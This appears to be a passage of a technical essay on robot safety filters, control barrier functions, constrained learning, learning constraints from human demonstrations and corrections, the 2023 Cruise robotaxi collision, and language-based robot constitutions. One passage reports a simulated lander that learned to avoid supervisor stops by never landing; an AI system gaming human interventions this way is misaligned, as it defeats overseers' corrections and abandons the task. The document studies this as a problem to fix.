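Here $u$ is an action and $f(x,u)$ is the state it leads to. $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the robot will have if it acts as safely as it can from now on. The equation holds because the margin is smallest either now, when it is $g(x)$, or later, in which case the robot does best by choosing the action that leads to the state with the highest $V$. The maximal safe set consists of the states where $V(x) \ge 0$.

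The arm's safest action is to brake fully, so the value is $V = d - v^2/4$ while the arm moves towards the hand. At a distance of 0.5 m, the current margin $g$ is 0.5 at both 1.0 m/s and 1.5 m/s, but $V$ falls from 0.25 at the lower speed to −0.06 at the higher one.

### Two ways to intervene

The simplest filter is a *last-resort switch*. It lets the task policy act without restriction while $V$ is positive, and switches to a fallback policy when $V$ reaches zero. The fallback policy takes the action with the highest safety value, which for the arm is full braking. The switch restricts the task policy as little as possible, but Oh and colleagues note that its interventions are often jerky. A sudden full brake could spill a mug of hot tea.

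A *control barrier function* makes the robot slow down earlier and more gently. It is a function $h$ that is non-negative inside a safe set, with a limit on how fast it may fall. In discrete time the condition is:

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\, h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the proposal, by minimising $\lVert u - u^{\text{task}} \rVert^2$. If the proposal already meets the condition, it goes through unchanged.

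With $h = V$ and a rate $\alpha$ of 0.2, the margin at 0.5 m and 1.0 m/s is 0.25 m, and at the next step it must be at least 0.20 m. If the filter acts every 0.05 s, an arm that holds its speed reduces the margin by exactly 0.05 m, which is the most the filter allows, so the arm cannot speed up. At the following step the margin may fall only to 0.16 m, so the arm must begin braking. The table compares the two filters when the task policy keeps commanding 1.0 m/s.

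| Time (s) | Switch: margin (m) | Switch: braking (m/s²) | Barrier: margin (m) | Barrier: braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.08 | 1.20 |

A measure of closeness to danger works as a barrier function only if, at every state in the safe set, the robot has some action that meets the condition. The braking margin passes this test because full braking leaves it unchanged. Distance alone fails it. With $h = d$, an arm at 0.5 m and 1.5 m/s would be 0.425 m away at the next step, above the required 0.40 m, so the filter would allow the motion even though a collision was already certain.

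Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the continuous-time version, for systems whose motion depends linearly on the control input:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

In this version $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero, so the limit on how fast the robot can approach the boundary tightens as it gets nearer. The condition is linear in $u$, so finding the nearest permitted action is a *quadratic program*, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step. The main theorem is that if $h$ is a valid barrier function whose gradient doesn't vanish on the boundary of the set, then any controller keeps the system in the set if it meets the condition and its output varies smoothly enough with the state. The same controllers bring the system back if noise or modelling errors push it out.

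Guaranteeing that the system returns to the safe set requires the condition to be achievable outside the set as well. Oh and colleagues note that a weaker definition, which requires it only inside the set, still guarantees safety but not this return. The braking margin meets only the weaker definition. At 1.5 m/s, full braking holds the margin at −0.06 m but cannot raise it before the collision.

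*Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) extends the method to the arm's whole surface, including the elbow and forearm. It proves that a filter needs to check only a finite number of points on the arm if it enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between the points.

### What the filter guarantees

Hsu and colleagues state the guarantee for a system with uncertain dynamics, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, where the disturbance $w_k$ can take any value in a bounded set $W$. For each state $x$, let $U^s(x)$ be the set of actions that keep the next state inside the maximal safe set for every disturbance in $W$. If a proposed action is in $U^s(x)$, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with an action from $U^s(x)$. A robot that starts inside the maximal safe set therefore never enters the failure set.

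The proof is by induction. By definition, every state in the safe set has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads to another state in the set. Since no state in the set is a failure, a robot that starts there and takes only permitted actions never fails.

The permitted actions depend on the physics, the strength of the motors, the disturbances and the failure set, not on the task policy's goal. The filter therefore protects the hand equally well whether the arm has a perfect objective or rushes because its objective rewards only speed. The same protection holds even if an intruder has rewritten the task policy to hit the hand, as long as the intruder cannot alter the filter or its measurements.

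Hsu and colleagues also show that a perfect filter does not reduce performance, in the sense that the best task policy running behind it does as well as the best policy that handles the task and the safety condition together. This holds only if the filter uses the maximal safe set and the designer chooses the task policy with the filter in place.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The robot starts inside the safe set.
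- The model and its disturbances cover everything that the arm, the mug and the hand actually do.
- The filter knows the state, or knows how wrong its estimate might be.
- The robot stays safe between control steps as well as at them.
- The filter finishes its calculation in time, and the motors carry out the result.
- The failure set includes the harm in question.

The last of these fails if nobody has thought of the laptop, and filters for harms that geometry doesn't capture need other methods.

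Disturbances can include people's movements. From 1.0 m/s the arm takes half a second to stop. If the hand moves towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, it covers 0.25 m in that time and uses up the entire margin. A filter designed for a hand at that speed would have to start braking immediately, and its guarantee would not cover a faster hand.

This is a *robust* guarantee, which covers every disturbance within the stated bounds. A *probabilistic* guarantee requires only that the chance of ever entering the failure set stays below some $\delta$, given an assumed distribution of disturbances. Hsu and colleagues consider this reasonable where uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. But it permits some failures even when every assumption is correct, and averaging can hide rare but severe events. Handling hot tea near a person's lap is closer to the cases that need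 a robust guarantee.

### Penalties and expected costs

A more familiar way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but this still allows harm when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose a faster route saves the arm a second, worth 1 point, and the penalty for contact with the hand is 50 points. If the fast route leads to contact once in 100 deliveries, the expected penalty is half a point, so the arm maximizes its reward by taking that route. A penalty of 200 points would reverse the choice. But if the chance of contact then fell to one in 1,000, the expected penalty would be only 0.2 points, and the arm would take the fast route again.

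*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps the cost separate from the reward and puts a ceiling on it. In one common form, which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe, the ceiling applies to the expected discounted total:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \le \epsilon$$

The expectation is over the trajectories $\tau$ that the policy $\pi$ produces, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later costs less weight. Suppose $c$ is 1 for each contact, there is no discounting, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. If a grandchild reaches across the table during one delivery in 100, a policy that hits the child's hand every time this happens satisfies the constraint.

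Other versions are stricter. A probabilistic constraint caps the chance that the total cost exceeds a threshold, which still permits occasional contact. An instantaneous constraint, $c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le \epsilon$, applies at every step and comes closest to a filter. But if $c$ measures only contact, it stays zero for the arm at 1.5 m/s and 0.5 m until the collision. The designer would need a cost that also counts states from which a collision is unavoidable, and that requires something like the safety value function.

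The bound also applies to only one policy in one environment. If the household gives the arm a new objective, the arm needs a new policy, and somebody has to check the cost again. The arm may break the constraint many times during training, because it has to try actions to learn their costs.

One advantage of constrained learning is that it can work without an explicit model of the dynamics. It can also limit harm that builds up over time, and it trains the task policy to avoid unsafe actions, whereas a filter intervenes only after the policy has proposed one. An engineer can use constrained learning to make violations rare and a filter to stop those that remain.

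### Wrong models and wrong measurements

Even if the filter calculates correctly, the arm can hit a hand when the filter's inputs are wrong. Suppose the filter uses a braking rate of 2 m/s², but a heavy mug reduces the actual rate to 1.5 m/s². The last-resort switch applies full braking when the hand is 0.25 m away, and the arm hits the hand at 0.5 m/s. If the brakes work as expected but the camera overestimates the distance by 5 cm, the arm hits the hand at about 0.45 m/s.

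Engineers can allow for such errors by enlarging the disturbance set, which makes the safe set smaller and the robot slower. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tests a filter designed to tolerate a mismatch between the model and the robot. In simulated sideways steps, a humanoid's feet overlapped by more than 3 cm without the filter. The filter kept them apart, and it also kept the robot's left hand clear of its torso. The comparison was with no filter at all, so it doesn't show how much the extra tolerance contributed.

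Timing errors have the same effect. At 1.0 m/s, a position estimate that is 0.1 s old is wrong by 10 cm. *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements for a working filter, along with a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

A constraint layer's guarantee may also not cover the time between control steps. The guarantee in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) holds only at the instants when the controller updates. An arm moving at 1.0 m/s with a control step of 0.05 s travels 5 cm between updates.

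### No permitted action, or no progress

A robot usually has several constraints, and sometimes no action satisfies all of them. Suppose tea spills from the mug when the arm brakes harder than 1 m/s², and an engineer adds that limit as a second constraint. In the table, the barrier condition requires 1.06 m/s² after 0.20 s, so from then on the quadratic program has no solution. A different rate $\alpha$ would not help, because under this limit the arm can stop from 1.0 m/s within 0.5 m only by braking at the full 1 m/s² from the start. The engineer has to recompute the safe set with the 1 m/s² limit. The arm at 0.5 m would then be on the boundary of the set and would have to brake immediately.

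*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find such conflicts in advance for systems with linear dynamics. It calculates the region in which the program has a solution and identifies the conflicts that tuning the barrier condition cannot remove.

Constraints often conflict when several robots share a space, and an engineer can't tell from a failed program alone why it failed. To find the cause, Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, compare how much the constraints require with how much the motors can supply. They then divide the work of avoiding each collision so that the robot with the least spare capacity has as much as possible. In 320 paired simulations, this cut the share of control steps with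 no permitted action from roughly 50% to 6.2%. The number of runs that violated safety fell from 118 out of 160 to 24 out of 160, which still left 15% of runs unsafe.

When no action satisfies every constraint, at least one constraint must be relaxed. In 52 such events, Sah and Keshavan's method identified an interaction between robots, and relaxing the constraint on it restored a solution 94% of the time. For the tea arm, the choice would be between spilling hot tea and bumping a hand. A program can find which constraints could be relaxed, but deciding which one should be requires knowing what the people concerned would prefer.

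A filter can keep a robot safe but also stop it from finishing its task. Ames and colleagues contrast safety, which requires that bad things never happen, with *liveness*, which requires that good things eventually do. A filter provides only safety. If the person's forearm rests across the direct path, the permitted action nearest to "go straight on" may be to stop just short of it. The task policy then proposes the same action at the next step, and the arm hovers there without finishing the task. Hsu and colleagues mention robots that froze among pedestrians, and prototype cars that left by the off-ramp because they couldn't secure a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway. The multi-robot filter in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter* likewise does not guarantee freedom from deadlock.

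### Filters without a proof

Computing the safety value function exactly is rarely practical for a whole robot. The standard method divides the state space into a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives $10^{28}$ cells.

A safety filter can avoid computing over a grid of possible states by using a simple backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt. Before accepting a proposed action, the filter predicts what would happen if the robot took that action and then performed the manoeuvre. It allows the action if the robot would avoid failure throughout and end somewhere it can safely remain. Such filters may forbid safe actions, because a different manoeuvre could have kept the robot safe where the backup would fail. *Backup-Based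 Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs that use a backup manoeuvre.

Another way is to train a neural network to approximate the value function. Oh and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning in a car-racing simulator, without giving the filter access to the simulator's physics. They learn a function $Q(x,u)$, the safety value of taking action $u$ in state $x$ and acting as safely as possible afterwards, so the filter needs no model of the car when it runs. According to their review of related work, learned filters can handle tens or even hundreds of state variables.

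Learning the value function from data gives up the proof of safety, because the guarantee holds only for the true value function. A network that assigns 0.05 to a state whose true value is −0.05 will let the robot enter that state, from which it cannot escape. This is why Oh and colleagues call their fallback "best-effort". Some researchers recover a guarantee by treating the learned controller as untrusted and checking its predicted outcome with a separate method while the robot runs. That check needs its own assumptions about the dynamics, so it brings back part of the modelling that learning was supposed to avoid.

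### Task policies that lean on the filter

A task policy trained for speed has no incentive to stay away from the safety boundary, so the filter may have to correct its actions at every step. *SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in simulations where three carriers move a shared load through gates, corridors and a maze. Adding a barrier-function filter to the learned policies reduced collisions by 98.5%, but also lowered the success rate from 67.3% to 59.3%.

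Part of the problem is that the learning process can't detect the mistakes the filter corrects. Suppose the fastest permitted speed is 0.6 m/s. Whether the policy proposes 0.9 or 1.1 m/s, the robot moves at 0.6 m/s and receives the same reward, so training doesn't correct the proposal. Mathematically, once the proposal exceeds the limit, the filter's output doesn't vary in the direction that crosses the constraint, so the learning signal in that direction is zero.

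Li and colleagues replace the filter with a softer version in the part of the training calculation that adjusts proposals. The soft version penalises violations with strength $\kappa$, which leaves a fraction $1/(1+\kappa)$ of the signal when there is a single constraint. The exact filter still determines what the robot does. Using the soft version in training reduced the proportion of proposals that violated a constraint by 48.8% and the size of the filter's corrections by 85.2%. Together with a second change that coordinates learning across the team, it raised the success rate to 71.0%, higher than that of the unfiltered policies, with 0.5 collision steps per thousand.

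Relying on the filter is a safety problem as well as an efficiency problem. A robot at the boundary of what the filter permits has no margin, so a small error in the model or the sensors can cause harm. Li and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if a permitted action exists and the model's error over one step is bounded. In one L-shaped corridor, the ordinary filter reduced steps with collisions from 85.2 per thousand to 10.3, but did not eliminate them.

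A policy trained in this way proposes better actions, but its objective may still be wrong. It learns to anticipate the constraints that the filter enforces, but the filter doesn't correct for harms outside the failure set, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid them. The robot arm in the tea example would learn to slow down near hands but would keep passing over the laptop.

### The Cruise robotaxi collision

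Every filter needs a safe fallback. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) later filed with the California Public Utilities Commission includes a root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

According to that analysis, the taxi hit the woman at about 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It should have stayed there, but its laser sensors had detected only her raised leg just before the collision, and the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. It therefore chose to pull over and stop in the outermost lane, a less severe response than an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

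The taxi started moving again 1.83 seconds after the impact, reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet. It stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which triggered a separate fault response. One of the car's side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

Cruise reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that all 950 units of its driverless software had a defect in how they chose a response after a collision. The company wrote that a taxi with the updated software would have remained stationary. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024) that Cruise had agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for leaving the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety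 regulator. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

Cruise's post-collision software assumed, as a safety filter does, that its fallback would lead somewhere safe, though it was not a safety filter in the formal sense. The industry calls the intended result a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this term means only a stable, stopped state and does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Reaching that state may also require moving, which was the dangerous part in this case. Koopman argues that after a probable collision with a pedestrian, the taxi should at least have needed permission from its remote staff before it moved. It waited about a twentieth of a second, and was already pulling over when the staff connected.

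This taxi moved when it should have stayed still, unlike the driverless taxis that blocked fire engines by stopping. A robot arm serving tea can leave a hot mug over someone's lap if it freezes, but if it retracts, it could pull the person out of their seat by a sleeve caught in the gripper.

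## Learning constraints from demonstrations and corrections

A safety filter protects only against the harms in its failure set, which an engineer normally specifies manually. A collision with a person's hand is easy to specify, but many other limits are not. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot waiter that must not spill food from its tray. The rule would have to relate the robot's speed to the weight of the food and the robot's surroundings. Limits also differ between people, since a robot a foot away may feel safe to one diner but not to another. The engineer also doesn't know details of each home, such as that a particular household keeps a laptop on the tea table.

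People can often demonstrate a constraint that they could not write down. A carer who guides the robot's arm by hand will probably move the mug round the laptop without thinking about it.

### Inferring a constraint from safe demonstrations

*Inverse constraint learning* infers a constraint from demonstrations that satisfy it. It also needs the reward for each demonstrated task. If the demonstrator did not take a path with a higher reward, the method infers that a constraint forbade it.

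Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe a common version that alternates between two steps. The inner step trains a policy $\pi_k$ for each task $k$ to earn as much reward $r_k$ as the current constraint $\hat c$ allows:

$$\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, \hat c) \le \delta$$

Here $J$ is the expected total over a run, and $\delta$ is a small allowance. The outer step looks for the constraint that penalises these policies most heavily compared with the demonstrator's policies $\pi_k^E$:

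$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^E, c) \right]$$

The full method also averages over the policies from earlier rounds. In practice, the outer step trains a classifier to distinguish states the learner visits from those the demonstrator visits.

Suppose the tea arm is rewarded for speed. With no constraint, the learner carries the mug straight over the laptop, but the carer's demonstrations go round it. The classifier then marks the space above the keyboard as forbidden, so the next policy must take a different route.

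Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, prove a strict form of this inference. If the demonstrator's path has the highest reward the constraint permits, any path with a higher reward must break the constraint somewhere. They use this result to avoid collecting unsafe data. Their program learns a model of the robot's motion from safe demonstrations, uses the model to simulate random changes to the demonstrated actions, and treats every change that would increase the reward as a likely violation. In five simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies broke the true constraint 35% to 97% less often than those from an earlier method, which also used data from possibly unsafe runs. The policies still broke it sometimes, in one task at about 15 of every 1,000 steps.

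The proof assumes a perfect demonstrator and a known reward, and both assumptions are doubtful for a partially aligned robot. A carer who takes the long way round out of habit gives evidence for a constraint that does not exist. The reward that the program treats as known is only the specified objective, so if the carer moves the arm slowly because they like a quiet kitchen, the program may infer that moving fast is forbidden. Mistaking a preference for a prohibition usually makes the robot too cautious rather than dangerous. To reduce this caution, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) scores each action on both its expected reward and the estimated safety of the state, but the robot may then take some potentially unsafe steps.

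### What the method recovers

Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal version of inverse constraint learning recovers not just the failure set but the larger set of states from which failure is inevitable. Control engineers call this larger set the *backward reachable tube*, and it is everything outside the maximal safe set. It includes the state in which the arm is moving at 1.5 m/s half a metre from a hand.

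A demonstrator who never fails also never enters the tube, because failure would follow. Since the failure set lies inside the tube, staying out of the tube also avoids the failure set. The two constraints therefore have exactly the same best policies, and we cannot determine from any number of safe demonstrations which one the demonstrator is following.

The classifier settles which set the method marks. In the idealised version, the learner and the demonstrator both act with enough randomness to visit every state that their constraints leave open. If $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are the frequencies with which the learner and the demonstrator visit state $s$, the best classifier gives it the score

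$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}$$

The learner starts with no constraint, so it sometimes enters the tube, but the demonstrator never does. The score is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars that had to drive round a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed them. The agile car could reverse faster than the disturbance could push it, but the sluggish car could hardly reverse at all. The researchers trained a constraint for each car on about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and separately calculated each car's true tube on a grid. Each learned constraint resembled its car's tube, with some errors that the researchers attribute to gaps in the demonstrations. The sluggish car's tube was larger than the agile car's, which was almost the same as the obstacle. That may explain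 why earlier work, much of it on agile robots, gave the impression that the method recovers the failure set.

The result is useful when the robot stays the same. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses it to train barrier functions, because an ideal learned constraint separates safe states from states from which failure is unavoidable.

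### Moving a learned constraint to a weaker arm

A tube depends on how well the robot can brake and steer, so a constraint learned on one robot may be wrong for another. Suppose the carer gives the demonstrations on an arm that brakes at 2 m/s². An ideal learner marks as unsafe every state in which the hand is closer than the stopping distance, $v^2/4$. At 1.0 m/s, that distance is 0.25 m.

The household then replaces the arm with a cheaper one that brakes at 1 m/s², and someone copies the learned constraint to it. The new arm needs $v^2/2$ to stop, which is 0.5 m at the same speed. Positions between 0.25 m and 0.5 m still count as safe under the old constraint, although a collision is already certain there. A last-resort switch that uses the old boundary starts braking at 0.25 m, and the arm hits the hand at about 0.7 m/s.

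The transfer problem that Qadri and colleagues analyse is milder, because they train a new policy for the new robot and treat the learned set as something to avoid. If the cheaper arm plans with its true braking rate, it starts to slow down 0.5 m from the hand, as it should. It collides only if someone installs the old boundary as a finished filter. In either use, a constraint learned on the cheaper arm and moved to the stronger one makes the stronger arm keep 0.5 m away when 0.25 m would be enough.

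Qadri and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, collecting demonstrations on several robots, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. For the two arms, this overlap would be the strong arm's tube, which still includes states where failure has not happened yet but is unavoidable. The overlap would come close to the failure set only if one of the robots could stop almost instantly.

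### Corrections that give only a direction

Demonstrating a whole delivery takes strength and skill that the user of an assistive arm may not have. Xie and colleagues ask for less. While the robot moves, the person gives a direction such as "left" or "up", and the size of the correction doesn't matter. The robot repeatedly plans a short motion $\xi$ under a constraint with unknown weights:

$$g_\theta(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r\phi_r(\xi) \le 0$$

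An engineer chooses the features $\phi_j$ and a box $\Theta_0$ of possible weights $\theta$, called the *hypothesis space*. The method assumes that people correct the robot while it is still safe, since correcting it after a crash is pointless. It also assumes that, on average, corrections point towards a motion the person considers better, with safety counting for more as the robot nears the safety limit. Each assumption gives a linear inequality in $\theta$, so each correction cuts the hypothesis space along two flat surfaces, and the robot discards the weights that violate either inequality.

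The robot always acts on the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining space. One of the cuts passes through this point, so it removes a substantial part of the space whatever its angle:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_i)}{\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_{i-1})} \le 1 - \frac{1}{r}$$

If the weights the person would accept include a ball of radius $\rho$ inside the box, the robot finds acceptable weights within $K$ corrections:

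$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(\tau_r \rho^r / \mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_0)\right)}{\ln(1 - 1/r)} \right\rceil$$

Here $\tau_r$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $r$ dimensions. For a box 10 units wide and $\rho = 0.1$, the bound is 12 corrections with two weights, 96 with five and 1,867 with twenty. Learning is usually faster than this worst case, and a simulated two-link arm with five weights needed 25 to 30 corrections. But when the constraint has many features, the bound is too high to be of much use to a household.

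If all the acceptable weights lie outside the box, the cuts eventually shrink the remaining set until it has no volume and lies on the edge of the box. The robot can therefore report a probable failure when its final estimate is very close to the edge. In a pendulum simulation with a box that was too small, the estimates moved towards the edge and the program stopped after the seventh correction.

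That simulation tested what happens when the assumed range for the weights is wrong, but not when a feature is missing. An arm with no feature for laptops has to fit the person's corrections using other features. In their studies with people, Xie and colleagues used features that depend on the robot's position or tilt, which can mark off a region to avoid without identifying what is in it. Such a constraint is tied to a place, so when the daughter moves her laptop to the other end of the table, the arm will keep avoiding the empty spot and may pass over the keyboard.

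### The drone and arm studies

Fifteen students played two games in which they used a keyboard to teach a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated arm to reach through a slot. Each student made ten attempts at each game. A drone attempt succeeded if, after training, the drone reached its targets six times in a row without a collision. An attempt at either game failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the student gave up. The success rate was 89.3% in both games, and successful attempts took about 16 corrections on average.

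The same students then taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it, by pushing the arm by hand. Xie and colleagues sealed the spout during the teaching so that mistakes did no harm. The arm succeeded in 84% of attempts, after an average of about seven corrections. An attempt counted as a success if more than 50 grams of water went into the sink, even if some landed elsewhere.

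Mistaken corrections were the main cause of failure. In one drone attempt, a student pressed "up" at the start when the drone needed to go down, and never recovered. The method cannot restore weights it has cut, so an early mistake can permanently remove the correct ones. Xie and colleagues propose allowing some slack in each cut or screening out suspect corrections, but leave both to future work.

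### Stops, takeovers and spoken constraints

Pressing a stop button is easier still. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot's runs, possibly in simulation, and stops each one that becomes unsafe. The program stores the state at each stop and later raises an alarm when the robot comes too close to a stored state. It sets the alarm distance by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that assumes no particular distribution. If a future failure comes from the same source as the $N$ recorded ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among them. This guarantees that, on average, the alarm misses no more than a chosen share of unsafe runs. The smallest share it can guarantee is $1/(N+1)$, so a miss rate of one in 26 takes 25 recorded stops and a rate of one in 1,000 takes 999.

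When two people disagree about what is unsafe, Feldman and colleagues suggest keeping a separate unsafe region for each person and avoiding both. An arm that did this would go around the laptop if the daughter had been there to press the button, even though her parent doesn't mind the risk.

A robot that learns only to avoid being stopped may also avoid its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) simulates a lander whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. One learning method produced a lander that avoided stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. The tea arm could likewise avoid every stop by never picking up the mug. The paper's remedy is to start from an earlier policy that already does the task moderately well and penalise departures from it.

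People also step in for reasons other than danger. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot in three tasks and found that they tended to take over when the robot stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A program that treats every takeover as a sign of danger would therefore learn some unwanted constraints.

Speech can convey a constraint before anything goes wrong. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a person tells a wheeled robot what to avoid, a vision-language model finds it in the camera image, and the program adds that area to the failure set. The program then recalculates the tube for the robot's own dynamics, which avoids the problem of the copied constraint. Vague wording made the robot too cautious. In a simulated home gym, "floor mat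 and weights" blocked 0.83 times the correct area, but "exercise station" blocked about four times as much as it should have. Recalculating took about three seconds in one test, and an instruction given 12 seconds into the run came too late for the robot to stay out of the area completely, so it is safer to state constraints before the robot starts moving.

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) handles a wider range of instructions. A language model converts each one, such as "be quiet around the bed", into a template with an object, a clearance and speed limits, and a filter enforces these constraints. The filter predicts only a short way ahead and tests a random sample of motions, so it does not formally guarantee lasting safety.

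### Harms that never came up

All these methods depend on somebody reacting to a harm or thinking of it in advance. The targets in the drone game were above the gate, so the drone always rose as it approached, and most corrections came near the top edge. The learned boundary matched only that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone puts a target below the gate, even though the students had judged its flights satisfactory.

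Feldman and colleagues measured the same effect with a simulated quadcopter in a room with pillars, setting the alarm to miss 5% of unsafe runs. When even a quarter of the recorded failures came from the upper half of the room, the miss rate stayed near 5% wherever the test flights began. When none did, the miss rate rose steeply as more flights started in that half. The guarantee covered failures like the recorded ones, but not collisions with pillars the quadcopter had never hit.

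Learning can therefore reproduce the limits people have shown, but it cannot settle the second question, whether those limits cover the harms people care about. Demonstrations on a bare table can even be misleading. The carer repeatedly moves the mug through the space where a laptop will later stand, so a constraint based on position marks that space as safe.

More varied demonstrations help a robot learn constraints. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents a program that chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration to be as informative as possible. It recovered constraints more accurately than random choice did, including for a seven-jointed arm. But a person still has to think of changing the scene, for example by putting a laptop on the table, because the program chooses only the start and goal.

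## Safety rules in words for robots run by language and vision models

Large language and vision models can recognise many hazards that nobody has demonstrated to the robot, such as a hot drink spilling on a keyboard, because people have written so much about them. These models can now also take a safety rule as an ordinary sentence. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall how roboticists in 2009 explained why they had not built Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into real robots: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

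### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers use VLMs to control robot motion in two main ways, and *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests both in the same simulated household scenes.

One way is to train the VLM further to output movements instead of words, turning it into a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). At every step, a VLA receives the camera images and the instruction and returns a command for the arm. Some VLAs divide each direction of movement into small intervals and choose one interval per direction, much as a language model chooses the next word. Others produce a short sequence of continuous movements at once. The tea arm would receive a picture of the table and the sentence "bring the mug quickly", move a little, take a new picture, and repeat until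 the mug arrived. VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, and that training doesn't teach them to decline a command they can carry out.

The other way leaves the VLM unchanged and gives it a set of tools, such as "pick up the object at this point in the image", "move up" or "refuse". The model receives an image and chooses up to three tools. Ordinary software carries them out, and the model then receives the result. Chang and colleagues call this a *VLM agent*.

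Some robots combine the two. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that plans the steps of a task and hands each movement to a VLA. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest VLA, which also works this way. In a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines, the planning model tracked the workflow while the VLA moved a humanoid's arms and hands.

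### Why geometry misses the blanket

The safety filters described earlier need a margin function $g(x)$ that is negative when the state $x$ is harmful. If $x$ contains only positions and speeds, a blanket lying on a space heater can have the same $x$ as a blanket lying on a box of the same size. No $g$ can then forbid one and allow the other, because it gives both the same value.

An engineer could solve the problem for blankets by adding variables for what each object is and whether the heater is on, but the next object might be a towel or a newspaper. Sermanet and colleagues add the examples of a soft toy on a hot stove, a tilted wine glass and a knife that points at a person. The rule "do not cover things that produce heat" applies to the blanket, the towel and the toy, provided the model recognises them. However, a rule in words has no exact boundary, so a filter cannot calculate how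 close the robot is to breaking it.

### How a robot constitution is written and used

A *robot constitution* is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model reads along with each request. Asimov wrote general principles and left the robot to apply them. Sermanet and colleagues instead generate rules from pictures of particular scenes.

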